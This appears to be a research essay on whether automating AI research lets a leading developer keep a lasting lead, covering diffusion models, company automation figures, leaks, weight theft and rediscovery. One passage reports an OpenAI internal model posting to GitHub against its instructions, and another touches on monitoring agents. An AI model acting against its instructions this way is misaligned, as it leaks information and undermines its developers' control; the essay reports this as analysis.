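The 243-fold advantage calculated earlier assumes the delay stays at six months while research goes ten times as fast (3^5, instead of 3^0.5 at the usual pace). If the delay also shrinks to a tenth, about 18 days, the advantage falls back to 1.7-fold.

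The table applies each assumption to the example above. It uses a fixed delay of five months so that both kinds of diffusion start with the same gap.

| Assumption | Gap at the usual pace | Leader 10 times as fast | Leader and diffusion both 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress shared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None shared | Grows by 0.5 units a month | Grows by 9.5 units a month | Grows by 9.5 units a month |
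| Fixed delay of 5 months | 5 units | 50 units | 5 units |
| Follower closes 10 per cent a month | 5 units | 95 units | 9.5 units |

In the last row, d rises from 0.1 to 1. The steady gap falls from 95 units to 9.5, and the lag falls from 9.5 months to just under one. The gap is still larger than the original five units because the follower's own research hasn't accelerated. If that research also became ten times as fast, the gap would return to five units and the lag would be half a month.

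The follower's own research also explains why the gap is 95 units rather than 50. If both countries automate their research but d stays at 0.1, the steady gap is (10 − 5) ÷ 0.1, or 50 units, the same as with a fixed delay. A leader therefore gains most when only it automates.

In Gan's full model, both countries' research accelerates as their AI systems improve and their computing power grows. The leader's speed rises about 28-fold during an 18-month takeoff, while d stays constant. In a numerical solution using Gan's figures, the follower is at about 0.36 on the scale when the leader reaches 1. As in the simple example, the gap grows, in this case from 0.06 to 0.64. The lag falls from six months to about five, but the takeoff ends before it settles.

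### Where does 10.6 per cent come from?

Gan chose d so that the model would match two estimates from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI development. AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, wrote it in August 2026. The group estimated that the US led China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It expected catching up to take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distilling American models. It gave no calculation for either estimate.

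We need the second figure because we can't infer d from the present lag alone. A five-month lag fits a follower whose own speed is 0.8 and whose d is 0.04, or one whose own speed is 0.2 and whose d is 0.16. If a takeoff makes the leader ten times as fast, the first follower ends up 23 months behind and the second only about six.

A halt by the leader would distinguish between them. The follower keeps advancing, but it gains less from the leader every month:

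months to catch up = ln(1 + d × gap ÷ own speed) ÷ d

In the original example, the follower is five months behind but needs 6.9 months to catch up if the leader stops. With a gap of 95 units, the follower needs 30 months. A catch-up time much longer than the lag therefore suggests that the follower depends heavily on diffusion. In Gan's full model, if the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion.

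This estimate is sensitive to the assumed lag. If the catch-up time stays at a year, increasing the lead from four to eight months in the simplified equation lowers d from about 24 to 7 per cent, and diffusion's share of the follower's progress from 94 to 58 per cent. Nobody can check the catch-up time because American development has never stopped. Gan describes the diffusion figures as implications of the model, not measurements or causal estimates.

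The fitted follower also does surprisingly little research of its own, progressing only as fast as the leader would if the leader had 1.7 per cent of its computing power. AI 2027, by contrast, gives China's new national data centre about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, similar to a single top American company. A country with that much computing power would probably make more progress on its own than the fitted follower does, so it would need less diffusion to stay the same six months behind.

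The 81 per cent also covers more than algorithmic insights. Gan calls the transfer "algorithmic diffusion", but the estimate of China's catch-up time reflects distillation as well. A developer that protected its training methods perfectly but still sold access to its models would stop only part of the transfer that d measures.

### Could secrecy lengthen the lead?

In Gan's full model, halving diffusion (d) lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which roughly represents restrictions on its chips, lengthens it to 13.5. The leader in the model can use the extra months to pause for safety research without losing its lead. If it pauses for as long as it can, halving diffusion lowers the probability of catastrophe from 29 to 18 per cent.

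Gan leaves the downsides of secrecy out of this comparison. Rules strict enough to halve diffusion could also slow the leader's safety research, which would offset part of the benefit. The probabilities also depend on the assumption that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

Slower diffusion can go with a shorter catch-up time. When Gan keeps the follower six months behind but attributes 41 per cent of its initial progress to diffusion instead of 81 per cent, the follower catches a halted leader in 7.6 months instead of 12. It does more of its own research, so it can keep going when there is less to copy. For a given gap, a leader that pauses therefore keeps its lead longer if its rival relies more on copying it.

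### Does a larger gap make copying easier?

If d is constant, a follower gains more from the leader the further behind it falls. This is partly reasonable, because a bigger gap leaves more to copy. But Bostrom argued that a project too far behind may be unable to use what the leader has found. East Germany also gained more from espionage in industries already fairly close to the West German frontier. If AI follows the same pattern, d should fall as the gap widens.

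The gap could then grow without limit. Suppose the follower can never absorb more than five units a month from the leader, however many are available. If the leader moves at 10 units a month and the follower's own research adds 0.5, the gap eventually grows by 4.5 units every month. Without this cap, and with d constant at 0.1, the gap would have stopped growing at 95 units.

Keeping d constant during a takeoff therefore already assumes a lot about the follower. In the original example, the follower gains 0.5 units a month from the leader. When the leader becomes ten times as fast and the gap settles at 95, the follower has to gain 9.5 units a month, or 19 times as much. Human engineers could hardly absorb new methods that quickly, so the follower would probably need AI systems to do much of the copying.

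## Would automating research inside one developer stop the leaks?

In the follower equation, a leader that automates its research pulls far ahead only if d, the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, doesn't also rise. But d combines many routes, from job changes to stolen files, and automation would affect each one differently. Automation's effect also depends on how many people still understand the research once AI systems do most of the work.

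| Stage | What AI systems do | Who understands a new insight |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists | Write code, run experiments and fix errors under close direction | Most of the people working on it, much as before |
| AI leads under supervision | Complete most of a task from a general instruction | The supervisor and anyone who reads the results |
| Few people follow | Choose problems, test solutions and put the best ones into use | A handful of people, or nobody in full |

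### How far has automation gone?

In September 2026, Anthropic published ratings of its own AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Work led by Claude is rated AL4, which means AI can complete most of a task while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None had reached AL5, which would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy a solution without help, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

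In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still decided which results to pursue.

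Anthropic has released newer figures in its filing for a stock market listing. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. An engineer can still understand code she asked Claude to write, so this figure doesn't show how many people know the methods in it.

Both companies seem to be moving from using AI as an assistant to letting it lead research under supervision. At least 64 per cent of Anthropic's research was still at AL3 in August, and neither company's figures give evidence of research that few people follow.

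The companies produced all these figures themselves. Anthropic based its index on internal records such as Slack messages, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress its progress, because it is telling investors that using Claude internally strengthens its lead. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures of this kind.

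Even accurate figures could mislead. Anthropic's index measures a share of work, and the 26 per cent that Claude leads might include few of the important discoveries. Hours of agent activity are even harder to interpret. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees by August, but agents spent about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for people. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, the agents did about 1.2 hours of work for each human hour.

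### Would fewer people know each insight?

Automation could reduce leaks because fewer people would know each insight. Suppose a developer's 1,000 researchers find 50 insights a year, and 200 of them learn each one. The average researcher then knows ten insights, or 20 per cent of the total. If AI agents raise the total to 500 and only 20 researchers learn each one, the average researcher still knows ten, but that is now only 2 per cent of the total. A rival that hires one of these researchers would learn as much as before but fall further behind.

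There are small signs that researchers already depend less on each other. OpenAI reports that its researchers now post less often in one of its main internal channels for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. A researcher who asks an agent for help has one less chance to hear what her colleagues are doing.

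But the number of people who could leak is still growing. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and that its technical hiring increased even though junior staff made up a smaller share of it. Managers there have doubled the number of code changes they make, so more kinds of employee now work directly on the code. In AI 2027, the leading company lets far fewer people see its secrets as automation advances. Anthropic could also restrict access while it hires, but it has published no figures on how many employees have access.

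Supervisors also keep the knowledge that is easiest to pass on. Someone who gives an agent its instructions and reads the results can explain the main idea to a friend, even if she has never seen the code. Many people still look at the code, too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming.

Anthropic's hiring managers now care more about autonomy and judgement than about specific technical expertise, NDTV reports. Employees can legally take those skills to any employer. The company still counts losing key staff among its business risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company also warns that outsiders could pressure its employees or apply for jobs under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO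 filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Both warnings suggest that its employees still know things worth taking.

If few people followed the research, far fewer ideas would leak through hiring and gossip. But someone would still have to approve using a new method in an expensive training run, and would probably want to know what it did.

Automation might have less effect on publishing, because the leading companies already withhold most of their best methods. A company whose agents do the research would still have one less reason to release papers, since it would have fewer scientists to recruit with a promise that they can publish.

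### Would the methods work anywhere else?

Some of what agents produce is useless to rivals. Staff at OpenAI say agents are especially good at fixing problems in the company's own research infrastructure. Those fixes speed up OpenAI's research, but a developer that uses other software has its own problems to fix.

More advanced agents might go further and find thousands of small adjustments that work only together, on one company's chips and with its training data. A departing employee could then describe any one of them without helping her new employer much, because the employer would have to reproduce the whole system, which is much harder than copying a single idea.

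How likely this is depends on whether AI systems do research in roughly the way people do. They now write ordinary code, run experiments and monitor training runs. A general method they find this way, such as a better optimizer, should transfer as easily as one a person finds. A thief who copied the entire code base would also get the thousands of adjustments in working order, and the thief's own agents could do much of the work of adapting them to other machines.

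### Agents leave records

Much of what a human researcher learns from a failed experiment stays in her head. An AI agent's plans, failures and changes of direction are more likely to end up in a file, because other agents need them to continue the work and the company needs them to check what the agents did. A thief who copies those files gets knowledge that a human researcher would often not have written down.

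Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system examines the activity afterwards. According to Mint, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If each decision's record took up one kilobyte, the month's records would fill a terabyte, half the size Dean assumed for a frontier model's weights. Someone copying all of it would risk detection, but a summary of which experiments worked could fit on a page.

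A company could protect its methods by keeping fewer records, but that would make misbehaving agents harder to catch. Efforts to make AI research safer can also let more people see it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access to its systems and data comparable to its employees' access.

Internal AI assistants can also carry secrets between a company's compartments. If an assistant can search every document, a researcher may receive part of a secret method in answer to an innocent question. The company can prevent this by limiting the assistant to files the researcher may open. That doesn't help if the assistant was trained on the secret material, because it may then suggest the method to anyone working on a similar problem. Google's engineers already use an internal coding assistant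 trained on the company's proprietary data, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). A separate assistant for each compartment would be safer, but each would draw on less of the company's research.

Agents can also release information themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, against its instructions. A company can cut agents off from the internet, but it can't deter them with the threat of dismissal that helps keep human employees quiet.

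OpenAI's experience that summer gives some idea of how tighter controls affect research. In August it restricted Astra, its most capable model, to research environments with higher security, because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. During the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of that drop. This kept nearly all of OpenAI's chips busy, but the figures don't show how much useful research it lost by making the switch.

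### Stealing the researcher along with the research

Until recently, a thief who took a model's weights got a working product but little of the know-how needed to build the next one. But if the model can do AI research, the thief could run many copies of it to look for new methods, including the ones the original developer kept secret. AI Frontiers argues that automated research therefore makes internal models much more valuable to steal, and that a country hoping to reach the frontier would need to steal them before their release.

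A thief who stole the automated researcher would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of Anthropic's chips, the thief could run perhaps 3,000 agents to Anthropic's 30,000, if each agent needed the same resources, and would have fewer chips left for the agents' experiments. The original developer would also soon have a better model, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. The thief could steal that model too, so the developer would have to protect every new version.

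Security around internal models has failed before. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025, an employee of the American government's cost-cutting office accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. Such access lets outsiders query a model but doesn't give them its weights. If the model could do research, outsiders might be able to train a copy on its outputs or use it for their own research.

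Google wrote in its Gemini 2.5 documentation that its security was in line with the second-lowest of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights. Weights are still easier to guard than insights, so automation could replace many small leaks with one large risk, theft of the weights, that the company can control better. If its security failed, though, the thief would get far more than any departing engineer could take.

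### Keeping the best model inside

A developer that doesn't sell its best model prevents rivals from distilling it, and may also keep them from learning that a new technique works. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally for an extra six months, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had to justify their spending on reasoning models without being able to point to o1.

Developers already use models internally for months while they test and refine them. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it did not plan to release the model for months. According to AI Frontiers, such delays are likely to become more attractive as models get better at research, because selling a model gives competitors the same tool that is speeding up the seller's own work.

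A developer that withholds a model gives up revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, Rai reports, and this income helps pay for its computing power. A developer that held back its best model could lose customers to a competitor that didn't. It might instead sell a general model and keep a version specialised for research to itself, which would protect the most sensitive abilities while giving up less revenue.

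For now, AI companies sell tools that help their rivals automate research, and a rival that can buy a good research assistant doesn't need to know how it was built. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public code changes on GitHub, according to The Next Web.

### Could rivals' agents find the same methods?

Secrecy can't prevent independent rediscovery, and automation would speed it up for any rival that also automates. Suppose there are 1,000 possible improvements to language models, all equally easy to find. In a year without automation, the leader finds 50 and its rival finds 40.

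| Who automates | Leader finds | Rival finds | Found by both | Share the leader has to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 40 | 2 | 96% |
| Only the leader | 500 | 40 | 20 | 96% |
| Both | 500 | 400 | 200 | 60% |

The overlaps are averages that assume both companies search at random. Agents trained on much the same papers might try similar ideas in a similar order, which would increase the overlap. But each discovery may make others possible, which could enlarge the supply of possible improvements and reduce the overlap. Rediscovery limits the lead but doesn't remove it, since the leader's private stock still rises from 48 insights to 300 when both companies automate.

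Agents could also help a rival reconstruct a method from stolen or leaked material. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results on CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI system has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Over fifteen months, success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum. This suggests that a rival with stolen code could soon get it running. A rival with only a description would have more work to do, because agents still do much worse on PaperBench, where they have to write the code from the paper.

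As agents improve at that work, short descriptions of an idea become more dangerous to leak. An engineer who changes jobs might remember only that her old employer had changed how it scored long answers during training. Her new employer could have agents test a hundred versions of the idea, which would use computing power but little of its researchers' time. Automation would then leave fewer people able to reveal the idea, but make each careless remark more useful to competitors.

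### The cases for and against a lasting lead

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that automation could change where the leader's progress comes from. In an earlier example, a leader adopted 100 new insights a year, 40 from its own research and 60 from public work. If automation raises the 40 to 400 and public research stays the same, 87 per cent of the leader's insights come from its own research. A leader that produced nearly all its own insights would largely escape the automatic shrinking of leads that made Kokotajlo withdraw his argument for hoarding. If few people followed the work and the company didn't sell its best model, rivals would have little to copy.

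This case requires one developer to automate well before the others. So far, the leading American companies have automated at almost the same time. Agents' hours overtook human hours at Anthropic in March 2026, and at OpenAI's research organisation in about June. The two companies count hours differently, so the three-month gap is rough, but it doesn't suggest that either is automating alone. Each also has a strong reason to keep up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it fully automates the process by which each AI system helps build the next.

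The opposing argument is that rivals would automate their research too. They would buy similar agents or build their own, and use them to fill the gaps in what they hear and find many of the same methods independently. The leader's knowledge would also accumulate in logs and weights, where one theft could capture years of work. The theft wouldn't require an insider, because a misconfigured server would be enough to give outsiders access.

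The second case is stronger while people still supervise the work, because the companies have more staff than before, those staff know the main ideas, and the best agents are mostly for sale. The first case becomes more plausible if one developer automates its research to the point where few people follow it, gets there several months before its rivals, and keeps the system for itself. A lead of a few months might be enough if its research had become ten times as fast. That developer would have to worry less about gossip and much more about theft.

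### What would show which case is right?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing data come from tests of what AI systems can do, which may not reflect how much research companies have automated. It proposes measures that would track automation and its consequences more directly. For leaks, the most useful observations would compare what a leading developer has with what its rivals can do.

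| What to watch | If automation is stopping leaks | If ideas still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a leader's internal and released models | Grows, and rivals don't match the internal models | Stays small, or rivals match the internal models before their release |
| Performance of rival developers' models for the same training compute | Moves further apart | Stays close |
| Number of people who know the newest methods | Falls as research speeds up | Stays level or rises |
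| Source of the methods a leader adopts | Almost all from its own research | Still largely from outside |
| Time rivals take to match an improvement that users can't see | Stays the same or rises | Falls about as fast as research speeds up |

A growing gap between a company's internal and released models would be the easiest of these to misread. Companies also delay releases for safety testing, or because they lack the chips to serve customers. Even a company with a large gap may not be ahead, because its rivals may be withholding equally good models. Evaluators with access to several companies could compare their internal models directly.

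A developer could also measure how quickly an idea can be rediscovered without waiting for its rivals to do it. It could choose a valuable insight that only a few of its staff know, give a separate group of agents the public literature and the tools its competitors have, and time how long they take to find it. A second group could get the same materials plus a one-sentence hint. If the first group needed a year and the second a week, keeping the insight secret would be very valuable, but if both succeeded within a week, secrecy would gain the company almost nothing.
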